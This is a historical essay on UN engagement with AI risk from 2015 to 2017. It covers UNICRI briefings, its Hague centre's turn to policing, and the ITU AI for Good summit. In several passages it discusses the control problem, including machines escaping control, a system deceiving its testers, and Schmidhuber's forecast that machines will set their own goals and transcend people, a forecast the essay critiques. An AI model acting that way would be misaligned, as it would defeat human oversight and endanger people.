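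In March 2016, UNICRI ran a two-day media course with the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch institute for international relations. Five of the seven featured speakers, including Bowerman, had also spoken to the chemical weapons delegates in November. The other two were Sharkey and Hallie Siegel, a former managing editor of the robotics news site Robohub.

UNICRI's report on the course, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), quoted both newcomers but not Bowerman. Siegel said the popular imagination turns to "Terminator-style robots taking over the world", and asked for journalism about the economic, legal and political forces behind automation. Sharkey talked about robots that care for children and the elderly, perform surgery or help criminals. He wanted regulation that holds the people behind the robots responsible without stifling innovation.

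Officials from Europol, the OPCW and national delegations in The Hague joined a public debate on the last day. The experts agreed that AI would help with climate change and food production. UNICRI reported nothing about long-term AI risk from either day. Bowerman had talked about the control problem four months earlier and probably did so again, in which case UNICRI's staff chose not to report it.

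### The two diplomatic briefings of 2016

The next General Assembly side event was about terrorism and CBRN materials. Beridze's slides date it to October 2016, but UNICRI's *High-level Side Event on CBRN Risk Mitigation* (2016) gives 29 September, from 3 to 6 p.m. The AI part came nearly two hours into the recording, about as late as Tegmark and Bostrom's had the year before.

The outside AI speaker this time was Landon Downs, president of 1QBit, a company that writes software for quantum computers, which use quantum effects to speed up certain calculations. Beridze paired Downs with Tegmark and Bostrom on a slide showing that UNICRI had discussed new technology with academics in 2015 and with the private sector in 2016. The other experts, from bodies such as the FBI, Yale University and a British defence laboratory, discussed AI alongside very small drones, biology and cyber security.

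UNICRI's *The UN Group of Friends on Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN)* (2016) repeats, almost word for word, the sentence from October 2015 about why autonomous systems would appeal to terrorists. Offices often reuse text, so the repetition is weak evidence of what the panel discussed. The item also reports that the Group of Friends planned a draft General Assembly resolution for 2017, apparently on CBRN risks. CBRN security therefore had a group of governments ready to put a resolution to a vote, while AI had only a place on the panel and UNICRI's announcement that it would open a centre.

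The second chemical weapons briefing, on 28 November 2016, was mostly about data. The programme, OPCW's *Emerging Technologies and the CWC* (2016), begins with a forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020. An expert from the International Atomic Energy Agency spoke about wearable technology for inspectors, a forensic scientist about tools for investigating CBRN crimes, and a police commissioner about finding criminals with big data. There was also a robot demonstration. The dangers listed in the programme are cyber-attacks, leaks of sensitive information, and misuse by terrorists and criminals.

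Forman's talk that day shows why this suited the audience. Forman (2016), in *Emerging Technology and the work of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*, quoted the official account of the London bombings of July 2005, which noted that fumes from the bomb-making had killed the tops of plants outside the windows. Sensors might pick up such traces before anyone is hurt. In a test in Denver, three cars collected 150 million air-quality readings in 750 hours of driving. No inspector can read that many, so software that finds the unusual ones would be very useful. The worst it can do in this role is give a wrong reading, which a person can check. Forman was also wary of hype, and put the question "How Much of This Should we Really Believe?" on one of his last slides.

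### "An Existential Risk?"

Beridze spoke immediately after Forman. The programme gave him ten minutes, and he had 26 slides, or about 23 seconds for each.

Beridze began with the spread of military robots, from a few drones and no ground robots in 2003 to tens of thousands of each in 2016. The main part of the talk opened with a slide headed "Risk-Benefit Duality" and covered the benefits first. He framed them around the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals for 2030 that UN members had adopted in September 2015. AI could help small producers find the best markets, predict disease outbreaks, plan lessons for individual pupils and analyse disaster information. For this audience he added inspections in contaminated or hostile places, under the heading "The 3Ds – Dull, Dirty and Dangerous".

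He then turned to risks, with one slide on the radioactive drone in Tokyo and one on the drone flights over French nuclear sites. The French flights had led a British nuclear expert to warn that Britain's nuclear facilities were at serious risk from terrorists with drones.

The sixteenth slide is headed "An Existential Risk?" and has no written points beneath it. The question mark was Beridze's usual heading style rather than a sign of doubt. He also used one in "New opportunities?" and in "New Risks?", which appeared above references to drone flights that had certainly happened.

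It is not known what he told the delegates about the slide. At the average pace, he had time for two or three sentences, enough to say that some experts fear losing control of very capable machines but not enough to explain why. The slide also came right after two on terrorists and drones, so a delegate could easily have taken the existential risk for a larger version of the same thing.

The next slide was headed "International legal framework" and also had no written points. Beridze then presented UNICRI's programme, which aimed to identify risks and benefits, bring experts and policymakers together, and develop national and international policies. The remaining slides covered the planned centre and past meetings. UNICRI's standard talk still included long-term risk, but only as one of many headings.

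### The Cambridge workshop

The last of the six meetings took place at the University of Cambridge's business school, hosted by the school's Centre for Risk Studies. The call for applications, UNICRI's *Risks and Benefits associated with Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017), lists eight topics, including ethics, cyber security, quantum computing, the economy and the state of journalism about AI. The seventh is "long term issues of artificial intelligence and the future of humanity". Two speakers, Kyle Scott of the Future of Humanity Institute and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, worked on such questions. UNICRI's news item on the workshop, *Understanding the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017), names both men but doesn't quote them.

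Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE, opened with technology in general. In the proceedings, UNICRI's *The Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, he credits it with enormous benefits, such as longer lives, but says it also "paradoxically threatens our existence". He placed himself somewhere between the inventor Buckminster Fuller, who thought technology could make war obsolete, and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who believed its course was beyond human control. Karachalios blamed militarism, geopolitics, the fear of death and a "religion of 'do-ability'" among scientists for driving technology forward, and warned that people who resist these forces will not be rewarded for it.

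Karachalios and Bostrom both warned about losing control, but Karachalios thought societies lose it because they cannot stop themselves from building things, while Bostrom warned of a machine that escapes control after it is built. The two problems reinforce each other, since a society that cannot slow down is less likely to solve the control problem in time.

The lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield spoke about present-day AI. She said the law could not keep pace with it and that uses such as predictive policing might save lives but erode civil liberties. According to the proceedings, she wondered whether regulators might one day have to slow innovation, but thought no government was considering it.

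### Sharkey's objection

Sharkey disagreed that AI itself is the danger. "AI development is not posing any threat," he said in Cambridge. He thought the threat lay in how people apply it. He also hoped that workshops like this one would teach journalists to understand the technology and not get carried away with "terminators" in their reporting.

Sharkey's best evidence came from weapons, and the proceedings summarise his examples of systems moving towards full autonomy, including Russia's T-14 tank and the American X-47B aircraft. Such machines have trouble telling civilians from combatants, so an army that relied on them would struggle to obey the laws of war. Police forces could already buy a drone armed with pepper spray for crowd control. It keeps officers out of danger, but Sharkey feared that it could dehumanise violence and change the nature of policing. He also complained that engineering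 students learn their duties to clients but not to society.

Sharkey's position is practical for diplomats because in each case somebody can be held responsible, and governments have laws to apply or a forum for writing them. Stories about robot uprisings, which journalists sometimes invent, take attention away from these cases. In Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society*, a roboticist recalls agreeing with a reporter that a meeting on robot ethics was a rather dull story. The headline was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and he spent the next couple of days denying it on the radio. He calls an out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy and thinks AI needs the same care as any other new science.

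The counterargument is that good users do not solve the control problem, because even an honest and careful owner could give a powerful AI the wrong goal. Holding the owner responsible does not help much if courts and regulators can act only after the damage is done. A week before the first briefing in The Hague, the Future of Life Institute (2015) accepted that oppressive governments might use superintelligent systems for violence and that this deserved study, but it described such risks as "fairly separate from the superintelligence control problem".

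Sharkey could reply that people would also be the ones building and releasing such a machine. That is true, but it weakens his objection, because the builders would then be responsible for solving the control problem before releasing it. The real disagreement is whether such machines are likely enough to deserve attention now. In early 2017 Sharkey had the better advice for a reporter with one story to write, since the weapons were real and the public knew little about them. But his flat statement that AI development poses no threat went further than his examples supported.

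The two sides had less reason to disagree about "terminators" than it seems. The control problem does not require robots that hate people, or robots at all, so *The Terminator* gives a false picture of it. A journalist could stop mentioning the film and still report on long-term risk, though one who had heard of the risk only through the film would probably stop covering the risk too.

### What changed between the first and last meeting

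In November 2015 the speakers mainly discussed drones and AI. By February 2017 the programme still covered long-term risk, but had grown to include quantum computing, cyber security, the economy and the law.

A more important change was that, after November 2015, no researcher from an existential-risk institute is known to have spoken at UNICRI's briefings for diplomats. They spoke to journalists instead, in The Hague and in Cambridge, while 1QBit sent a speaker to each of the last three meetings. The people best able to explain the control problem were therefore no longer addressing diplomats, who, unlike journalists, can draft resolutions and put the problem before the General Assembly. With so few meetings, this may only reflect who was available, or an audience of weapons inspectors may have found sensors more useful.

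UNICRI's vocabulary changed too. The preliminary programme of 2015 gave Beridze's talk the title "Dual Use", an arms control term for things with both peaceful and military uses. Many industrial chemicals fit this description, and the danger they pose depends on who has them. A year later he used the phrase "risk-benefit duality", which is broad enough to include a machine that goes wrong even though its users mean no harm. But the phrase is so general that a speaker can use it without mentioning that possibility.

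Cindy Smith's statement for the November 2016 briefing shows the new tone. UNICRI reported that Smith, its director, wanted societies to be ready for the technological revolution and its risks, but said it was "absolutely critical not to suppress innovation". At the same conference a year earlier, Bowerman had told delegates that control had to come before capability.

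## The UNICRI Centre for AI and Robotics in The Hague, 2016–2019

When UNICRI held the Cambridge workshop in early 2017, it was already setting up a permanent centre for this work. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics formally launched in The Hague almost three years after it was announced in New York. During that time, UNICRI narrowed the Centre's purpose from the risks and benefits of AI in general to AI in crime, policing and the courts.

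### From announcement to launch

UNICRI's pages give different years for the start of the programme behind the Centre. UNICRI (2017), in its notice of the agreement with the Netherlands, gave 2014. The institute's first web page on the Centre gives 2015, and a later one, UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, gives "early 2015". The later year is more likely, because the earliest event on UNICRI's list of its AI activities is the New York briefing of October 2015. The 2014 date may refer to the first plans.

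Cindy Smith, the institute's director, announced the Centre at the General Assembly side event of 29 September 2016, as the first centre on AI and robotics in the UN system. It had no legal basis in the Netherlands until 7 September 2017, when Smith and Johan van der Werff, the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations, signed the host state agreement. UNICRI has since dated the Centre's opening to that month.

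The formal launch followed on 10 July 2019 at the Peace Palace, the seat of the International Court of Justice. According to UNICRI (2019), ambassadors, international officials, academics and business people came to discuss work the Centre had been doing since 2017. The keynote speaker, Neil Sahota of IBM, spoke on "demystifying AI" and praised the Centre for looking at law enforcement and the judiciary. Saskia Bruines, the city's deputy mayor, hoped that more UN-related organisations would come to The Hague. The city already had two world courts and the chemical weapons inspectors, and it welcomed a UN office for AI regardless of what the office studied.

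### What the host state agreement created

The official text, Tractatenblad's *Gastlandverdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Naties* (2017), mostly covers immunities, taxes and visas. It uses the words "artificial intelligence" only in the Centre's name.

The Centre is a branch of UNICRI, not a new UN agency. Under Article 2, its functions are those in UNICRI's mandate, which ECOSOC set in 1989, and any that later UN resolutions specifically about UNICRI might add. The Netherlands could therefore host the Centre but could not give it a wider task, such as overseeing the development of advanced AI.

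Under Dutch law the Centre is a legal person, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Nobody can sue it unless the UN Secretary-General waives its immunity, and Dutch officials need its consent to enter the premises, except in an emergency. The Secretary-General also appoints the head of the Centre and assigns the staff. The Centre's officials keep their immunity for anything they said or wrote in the job, even after they leave it, so Dutch law would not have prevented them from publishing an alarming paper about AI.

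The agreement has no end date. It ends if both sides consent or if the Centre moves away or completes its mandate, so a later Dutch government could not cancel it on its own. Three arbitrators would settle any dispute that the two sides could not resolve.

Dutch members of parliament did not vote on the treaty. The foreign minister, Zijlstra (2017), informed them in *Ter kennisname voorgelegde Verdragen* on 30 November that it did not need their approval, partly because the Netherlands had accepted the UN's privileges and immunities in a 1947 law. The treaty had by then been in force for almost three months. This procedure was routine, but it gave politicians one less occasion to ask what the Centre was for.

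### Money and staff

The agreement gives the Centre benefits in kind, including exemption from most taxes, police protection and public services at the lowest official rates, but it does not require the Netherlands to fund the Centre. In 2017 UNICRI thanked the Dutch government and the city for making the Centre possible. At the launch it named three supporters: the Dutch foreign ministry, the municipality of The Hague and the quantum software company 1QBit. It did not disclose any amounts or say whether the Dutch support was cash, office space or both.

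UNICRI's annual report for 2018, *Report of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, lists the Netherlands among the institute's main donors, as does its summary for 2017. Neither separates the Centre's funding from that of other projects, and UNICRI does not appear to have published a budget for the Centre for any of these years.

1QBit became a "strategic partner" on 2 July 2018. UNICRI (2018) reported that the company, which then had a team of 70 in Vancouver, would support the Centre as it developed activities and "innovative tools". The report that the Centre published with INTERPOL the next year suggests that quantum computers might "access all items in a database at the same time". This oversells the technology. The best-known quantum search method is much faster than an ordinary search, but it still needs hundreds of steps to find one item among a million.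 1QBit took part in the meeting behind the report, but nothing links the company to that passage. Many people were excited about quantum computing in 2018, so the claim need not reflect a donor's influence.

DutchNews.nl's *UN to set up AI and robot monitoring station in The Hague* (2017) reported that the Centre would start with two or three people. It has not grown much since, judging by the Dutch government's register of staff, Rijksoverheid's *UNICRI*, which lists Irakli Beridze as head, an associate programme officer and two fellows who arrived in May 2025. The register dates Beridze's service from 1 March 2019, but he had spoken for the Centre since 2017 and probably ran it from the beginning. With so few people, the Centre had to give up most other programmes if it chose one large one.

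### The stated aims

Smith said in 2016 that the aim was to "enhance understanding of the risk-benefit duality" of AI and robotics. The main intended result was for officials and policymakers to learn more about the risks and benefits and begin to discuss the risks and possible solutions "in an appropriate and balanced manner". UNICRI repeated the phrase about duality at the signing a year later, then began to write more specifically about crime.

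| UNICRI text | Purpose of the Centre | Dangers from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement and first web page, 2016–2017 | Understanding the "risk-benefit duality"; discussion of governance | Unspecified hazards to "human wellbeing, safety and security" |
| Notice of the signing, September 2017 | The same duality; monitoring global developments | Unspecified "challenges" |
| Later web page, undated | Risks and benefits "from the perspective of crime and security" | Misuse by criminals and terrorists, autonomous use of force, bias, loss of privacy, unemployment |
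| Notice of the launch, July 2019 | Understanding AI from the perspective of crime, justice and security | None |

None of these texts mentions superintelligence, AGI, existential risk or the loss of control over an AI system. The later web page comes closest, with the phrases "autonomous use of force" and "inherent potential for physical harm". Both could involve a machine that does something its operators did not intend, but a badly designed security robot would also fit that description.

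The Centre's early aims were vague enough to include the control problem, and its planned activities began with a "risk assessment". Smith's wish for a balanced discussion was sensible for most uses of AI, where society can accept some harm in return for larger benefits and correct its mistakes later. Balance is harder to apply to extinction, which no later benefit could make up for. UNICRI did not explain how it would weigh such a danger, and by 2019 it no longer raised the question in its description of the Centre.

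The later web page probably dates from before July 2018, when UNICRI held a global meeting on AI in law enforcement and national security, because UNICRI complains on the page that "no dedicated international discussion" of the subject exists. If so, the shift in focus to crime came within about ten months of the signing.

### The Centre in the press

News coverage in September 2017 made the Centre sound more dramatic. DutchNews.nl called it a "monitoring station", and the technology site Futurism called it a "watchdog center". In the first sentence of The Irish Times' *New UN agency set to monitor threats from AI and robotics*, Peter Cluskey wrote that some elements of the technology had recently been described as "the biggest existential threat" facing humanity. He did not say who had described them that way or explain the threat. The rest of the article is about criminals, autonomous weapons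 and jobs.

The Guardian's headline, *Robots could destabilise world through war and unemployment, says UN* (Boffey, 2017), went further by attributing a warning about war to the whole organisation. In the article, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reprinted, the only basis for the word "destabilise" is a conditional remark about the speed of change that one adviser, Beridze, had made to the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf: "If societies do not adapt quickly enough, this can cause instability."

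Beridze tried not to give the impression that the Centre opposed the technology. "We certainly do not want to plead for a ban or a brake," he said in the same interview. He wanted a network of experts and concrete projects for the Sustainable Development Goals, and promised that the Centre would not be "a talking club". In the articles, his main worries are crime, unemployment and social instability, and he says nothing about machines escaping human control.

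The Centre could not carry out inspections, demand information or impose penalties, as a real watchdog can, though UNICRI's own use of the word "monitor" probably encouraged the idea that it was one. The host state agreement protects the Centre from interference by Dutch officials but gives it no authority over the companies and governments that build AI. It could observe dangerous research only from the outside, like any university department.

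### The work with INTERPOL

The Centre's main project up to 2019 was a programme with INTERPOL, the international police organisation, which had 194 member countries. The two organisations held their first global meeting on AI and robotics for law enforcement in Singapore on 11 and 12 July 2018. The 47 participants came from 20 countries and included 25 from law enforcement agencies and 14 from companies. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre, also took part.

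The organisers had asked the police representatives to bring posters about AI tools that their forces were using or might develop. UNICRI and INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019) sorts 26 uses by stage of development. Four were concepts, nine were prototypes and eleven were under evaluation. Only two had been approved for use: software that picks out legally privileged information, and a system that forecasts where and when crimes will occur. The prototypes included patrol robots, tools to find images of child abuse and a program for predicting "political protests and criminal activities".

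Grouping protests with crimes shows that police AI can be dangerous even when it works as intended. In a chapter headed "Ethics, Ethics, Ethics!", the report acknowledges that better surveillance threatens privacy and that police forces may lose the public's trust. It calls for systems that are fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. These standards are useful to people who buy software, but the report does not discuss whether police should forecast protests at all.

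The report treats AI as an instrument. Its introduction states that "a tool is only as good as its user". A later passage compares AI to the car, arguing that police forces of the early 1900s did not have to understand engines to benefit from cars, so officers today can concentrate on what AI does and leave the technical details to others. This is good advice for a police chief with a limited budget, but it is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's warning that machines can do harm even when their users are careful.

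The report's instructions for building a system rest on the same assumption. To detect shoplifting, for example, people first label thousands of video clips as theft or normal shopping. A program learns the difference from these clips and alerts the shop's guards when it detects a likely theft. If thieves invent a new trick, people label new clips and train the program again. This method depends on seeing mistakes after the launch and correcting them, which is reasonable for a shop camera but which Bostrom thought might be impossible with a superintelligence.

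UNICRI and INTERPOL knew about more advanced AI. An annex to their report describes AGI and defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system whose capabilities "far surpass those of humans". The main text calls human-level intelligence "still a distant notion" and says systems at or beyond that level "may one day be a reality". It says the police were interested, "at least for now", in narrow AI, meaning systems that do one specific task. This is a believable account of what police officers discussed in Singapore.

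The evidence on timing is weaker. The report cites a Future of Humanity Institute survey in which AI researchers expected the full automation of labour in about 120 years, and warns that such predictions are uncertain. But when researchers in the same survey were asked a differently worded question, about when machines would outperform humans at every task, they gave even odds of this happening within 45 years. A police officer who read only the longer figure would have concluded that the subject needed no attention for several generations.

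The institute had a greater influence on the pages about crime. UNICRI and INTERPOL took their list of threats from a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, whose 26 authors were led by Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute. That report divides attacks into digital (such as automated phishing), physical (such as armed drones that recognise faces) and political (such as faked videos). So in 2019 UNICRI still drew on the researchers who had brought it the control problem in 2015, but for their expertise on misuse.

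UNICRI and INTERPOL had few cases of misuse to report. They mention the radioactive drone in Tokyo and bomb-carrying drones used by Islamic State, and concede a "lack of empirical evidence" about AI in crime. They still advise the police to prepare, because the technology is getting cheaper and easier to use. This reasoning is sound and resembles the case for early work on the control problem, so a shortage of past cases cannot explain why the report passes over that problem so quickly. Police forces could prepare for criminals with drones by training staff and buying equipment, but they had no comparable way to prepare for a superintelligence.

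The report came out on 21 March 2019 (UNICRI, *New Report*, 2019). It has the usual disclaimer about official views. Its recommendations, none of which concerns AGI, include annual meetings, more pilot projects and a study of "new crimes" that use AI.

Other activities that year had a similar focus. UNICRI's list of news includes a 2 April event titled "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics - Reshaping the Future of Crime, Terrorism and Security". In early July, a week before the launch at the Peace Palace, UNICRI and INTERPOL held their second global meeting in Singapore. It was on "Artificial Intelligence for Law Enforcement", whereas the title of the first meeting had included "Opportunities and Risks". Participants examined four kinds of AI technology and their relevance to police work, according to UNICRI's notice of the meeting (2019).

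The Centre still works in this field. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists its priorities as criminal and terrorist misuse of AI, deepfakes, facial recognition, online child abuse, cybersecurity and the use of AI by police and courts. According to a UNICRI job advertisement, *Fellow (Law and Technology Research)*, the Centre also works with INTERPOL on AI-POL, a project on responsible AI in law enforcement that began in 2024 with European Commission funding.

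### A dropped concern, or a crime institute's mandate

The Centre does not appear to have abandoned the concern that led to its creation, although UNICRI's launch notice does not contain the word "risk". UNICRI had written about existential risks in November 2015, less than four years before the launch. On the Centre's first web page, it put the October 2015 briefing at the top of the past activities and linked to the start of the AI part of the recording, so visitors could hear Tegmark and Bostrom almost at once.

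Superintelligence was never among the Centre's stated aims, so the Centre broke no commitment to work on it. The 2015 briefing helped to start UNICRI's AI programme, which included drones, terrorism and the development goals from the beginning. The Centre inherited this broad interest in AI, and the control problem was only one part of it.

The other explanation is that UNICRI, as a crime institute, kept to work on crime. The Dutch government's guide for international organisations, Netherlands and You's *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, describes UNICRI's task as helping governments and others improve policies on crime prevention and justice. UNICRI's six priorities for 2019–2022 are all about crime, security or the rule of law. Trustees who had just approved these priorities would have had good reason to question a research project on the goals of future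 machines.

UNICRI's mandate only partly explains why it dropped the subject of superintelligence. Under the same mandate, unchanged since 1989, UNICRI had invited Bostrom and had hoped in 2017 that AI would improve health, education and energy, which are no more related to crime than superintelligence is. A short paper on the control problem could also have fit under one of its six priorities, "Security through research, technology and innovation". UNICRI could have continued to address the subject with little effort if someone in charge had wanted to.

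Between 2017 and 2019, the groups that wanted the Centre's help changed. Police forces had specific questions about tools they were already testing, and INTERPOL could bring them together and share the work. No ministry was responsible for superintelligence, and no government is known to have asked UNICRI for advice on it. The institute also changed directors. Smith signed the agreement in September 2017, Jafar Javan was acting director by July 2018, and Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas held the post at the launch. The new directors may have preferred work closer to the institute's usual field, but no published document shows that they made such a choice.

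The mandate is therefore the better explanation, as long as it is understood to have encouraged familiar work, not to have prohibited other work. UNICRI depended on voluntary contributions and had only two or three people in The Hague, so it had good reason to follow partners who brought a definite task.

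## The first AI for Good summit, Geneva, June 2017

On 7 June 2017, three months before UNICRI signed the agreement for its Centre in The Hague, a much larger UN meeting on AI opened in Geneva. The three-day AI for Good Global Summit brought together scientists who disagreed about how capable AI would become and how soon. Stuart Russell warned about machines that pursue the wrong goal, while the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber looked forward to AI spreading across the galaxy. ITU's published account of the summit gives Russell's warning one paragraph and at most hints at Schmidhuber's forecast.

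### A summit built around the development goals

ITU organised the summit with the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that offers prizes of $10 million or more for solving difficult problems. Twenty UN agencies were partners. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) gives attendance as over 500, although Houlin Zhao, ITU's Secretary-General, counted "more than 470 speakers and participants" on the last day. Either figure is about four times the audience of the October 2015 briefing in New York. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, dozens of universities and many governments sent people.

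ITU's programme, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists 12 plenary sessions and 16 smaller "breakthrough groups". The first day was for speeches on the state and future of AI. On the other two days, the groups met four at a time, and each set of four then presented its proposals to all participants. The programme describes these as proposals on "near-term, practical applications of AI". Such proposals would have been hard to make for superintelligence, which nobody knew how to build.

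| Theme | Breakthrough groups | Closest passage to long-term AI risk in ITU's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, ethics and society | Privacy and security; future of work; ethical development of AI; humans and machines | A "kill switch"; Asimov's laws of robotics |
| Common good and sustainable living | Prosperity; health; data for social good; smart cities | A general call to be aware of "risks and harms and dangers" |
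| Poverty reduction and capacity building | Hunger; education; disaster relief; equal access to AI | None |
| Investment and designing the future | Approaches by government and industry; investing for impact; measures of success; roadmap for collaboration | None |

No group dealt with long-term AI risk. Even the "designing the future" theme was about cooperation between governments, companies and charities. UN bodies led or co-led at least 11 of the 16 groups, mostly on subjects they already worked on. The World Food Programme took hunger, the World Health Organization took health and the International Labour Organization took employment. No UN agency was responsible for the control problem, so nobody had an obvious reason to propose a group on it.

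UNICRI might have been an exception, but it co-led the groups on education and on privacy and security. Irakli Beridze moderated the privacy and security group. The loss of control that its members discussed was over personal data. One panellist cited a study in which 91 percent of Americans agreed that they had lost control of theirs.

Besides the report, ITU published transcripts that captioners typed during the sessions. The transcript of the opening morning, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), has the same title as the programme and includes a warning that it may not be fully verbatim. For example, it has "improve crimes" where the report has "prevent crimes" in Guterres's remarks on his hopes for AI. Despite such errors, the transcripts are better evidence of what people said than the report, for which the organisers chose short passages from three days of talks.

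### Guterres's opening message

In a video message, António Guterres called AI a new frontier, with advances "moving at warp speed", and said it could improve predictions, prevent crimes and help governments serve people. He was also concerned about cybersecurity, human rights, privacy and the effect on jobs. Developing countries could gain from AI, he said, but "they also face the highest risk of being left behind". He offered the UN as "a universal platform for discussion".

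The message does not mention human-level AI or the loss of control over machines. But it is only a short greeting, and its concerns closely match the groups on the programme, so Guterres's staff may have written it to fit the event. The omission does not show that he had considered the long-term risk and rejected it.

Zhao told the participants that Guterres had telephoned him in February, talked for about 40 minutes and asked for briefings on AI. Guterres had also proposed a special UN advisory committee on AI, but wanted to wait for ideas from the summit.

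His personal representative in Geneva was Izumi Nakamitsu, who had become the UN's head of disarmament affairs five weeks earlier. She spoke about autonomous weapons, which she feared would make it easier to start using force and would spread to people with bad intentions. She said armies seemed more interested in machines with specific skills than in "broad-based AI that could replace humans". What armies wanted was a reasonable basis for a disarmament official's priorities, but it was little evidence of what companies and universities were trying to build.

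The moderator, the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, connected her subject with the control problem. He told her that many researchers who had signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons feared that the lack of a ban would destabilise efforts to keep AI safe and under control. The worry is plausible, because governments that cannot agree to keep humans in charge of a weapon are unlikely to agree on limits for something more powerful and more profitable. Nakamitsu replied that she had to be an optimist in her job, and discussed only weapons in her answer.

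### Schmidhuber on machines that will "transcend us"

Schmidhuber made the summit's most extreme forecast on the first morning. The organisers had listed him on the programme under the heading "Inspirations about the future". He ran an AI laboratory in Switzerland and had helped to develop long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that can remember earlier inputs. Google was using it for speech recognition and translation.

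Schmidhuber predicted that AI would match humans "within the next few decades" and then surpass them. He based his timetable on computing power. The same money buys about ten times as much of it every five years, he said, or a million times as much after 30 years. He expected small devices costing a thousand euros or so to one day compute as much as a human brain, and he did not expect the software to lag far behind. He thought AI would first reach the level of a small monkey and then reach human intelligence soon after, because evolution took about 3.5 billion years to produce a monkey and only some tens of millions more to produce people.

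He told the audience, "It is clear that they are going to transcend us." He said the machines would realise that nearly all resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on the Earth. They would set their own goals, expand "in a way where humans cannot follow" and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He thought people could "feel beauty in being part of this grander process".

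Schmidhuber also explained how to keep AI good in the meantime. Nobody can prove that children will always behave reasonably, he said, but parents educate them, and most become valuable members of society. His laboratory educated its robots in the same way, rewarding them for good behavior and punishing them for bad.

The forecast about computing power extended a trend that had lasted for decades. The comparison with evolution is much weaker, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and the time it took is a poor guide to how hard the remaining engineering will be. Schmidhuber's answer on safety has a bigger problem. Parents start with a child who already has human feelings, and a grown-up child still lives among people who can restrain it. As Bostrom had pointed out, rewards and punishments work only while the people giving them are stronger, and Schmidhuber had just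 predicted that they would not be. The abundance of sunlight in space also doesn't guarantee that machines would leave the Earth alone, since the nearest resources are usually the easiest to use.

Schmidhuber described a future much like the one Bostrom had presented to diplomats in 2015, in which machines far more capable than people act on goals of their own. Bostrom wanted researchers to prevent that future from ending in disaster, but Schmidhuber called it a privilege to witness the beginnings of it.

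Nobody challenged him. Marcus Shingles, the head of XPRIZE, thanked him and moved on to arrangements for the break. Shortly before, Rupert Stadler, the chief executive of Audi, had asked how people could "keep control" and how to make sure AI shares human values when it makes decisions. These were good questions, but nobody returned to them before the session ended.

ITU's report cites Schmidhuber on improvements to Google Translate and on the voice of Amazon's Echo speaker, but does not mention the galaxy. The closest passage describes "strongly divergent views" on whether humans will still have a role in the future, and adds "not necessarily, according to some participants!" ITU did not name these participants or give their reasons, and its only counterpoint was the hope of a partnership between humans and machines. Many readers would have thought the remark was about jobs.

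### The dispute over how near human-level AI was

Yoshua Bengio, whose research had helped start the boom in AI, spoke later that morning. He said the field was still "very, very far from human level AI". Nearly all of its successes relied on supervised learning, in which people give a machine the right answers for millions of examples or more. Most problems do not come with such answers. Systems trained this way also made "all kinds of crazy mistakes". He showed two pictures that looked the same to people. The machine classified the first as a dog and the second, which researchers had altered very slightly, as an ostrich.

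Bengio did not mean to discourage anyone. Even if all basic research stopped that day, he said, researchers would still have at least a decade of useful applications to build. He wanted them to spend more time on health, the environment and public services than on new gadgets.

Wallach asked Bengio whether scientists should slow down research if they could not guarantee its safety. Bengio did not think that "putting the brakes on the research" would help. He wanted regulation to apply when people start using a system, mostly in products. This is sensible for biased software, the problem he had in mind, because a regulator can test it before it goes on sale. It fits Bostrom's problem less well, because a machine that can deceive its testers might be dangerous before anyone tries to sell it. At the chemical weapons conference in 2015, Niel Bowerman had asked for control to come before capability,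 whereas Bengio's answer implied that the two could develop together.

The psychologist Gary Marcus of New York University went further that afternoon. "We are not nearly as close to strong Artificial Intelligence as many believe," he said in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Plenary 2* (2017). The AI researcher Andrew Ng had offered a rule of thumb that machines can do any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. Marcus called this half correct, since it holds only when there is an enormous amount of labelled data.

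He gave several examples of what the rule leaves out. An image program had described a picture as a refrigerator full of food and drinks, which no human would have done. A search engine could not give the price of a transistor at the time the Macintosh Plus computer came out, because the answer requires combining two facts. A tree-trimming robot must not saw off the branch it is sitting on, and nobody would want to teach it that with 50,000 examples.

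Shingles had opened the summit with a chart of computing power doubling for more than a century, and had predicted that an ordinary computer would match the human brain in calculations per second by 2023 to 2025. Marcus accepted that progress had been exponential in narrow fields such as chess, where scores can be plotted. He said there was "no data" for strong AI, and he saw no real progress between Eliza, a chatbot of the 1960s, and Apple's assistant Siri.

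This was a fair reply to Shingles, because calculations per second do not measure intelligence. But the lack of data also weakens Marcus's own claim. Without a way to measure progress towards strong AI, nobody could show that it was rising steeply or that it had stopped.

Marcus wanted strong AI and proposed building it at an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre outside Geneva. Thousands of researchers from different fields would work together, and the results would belong to the public rather than to "one corporation or eight individuals". The laboratory could also have worked on the control problem, but he justified it by the need for faster progress and fairer ownership. If it had sped up AI development without that work, it would have left less time to solve the problem.

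The argument resumed in the last session. In ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Plenary 12* (2017), an unnamed speaker in the audience, almost certainly Marcus, defended the CERN proposal and said that the field had worked on strong AI for years "and made no progress". Russell disagreed. He said that no "single magic bullet" would produce general-purpose AI, but that it has many components and some were old. Formal logic, for example, was about two and a half thousand years old. The moderator then stopped him because some people had to leave for the airport.

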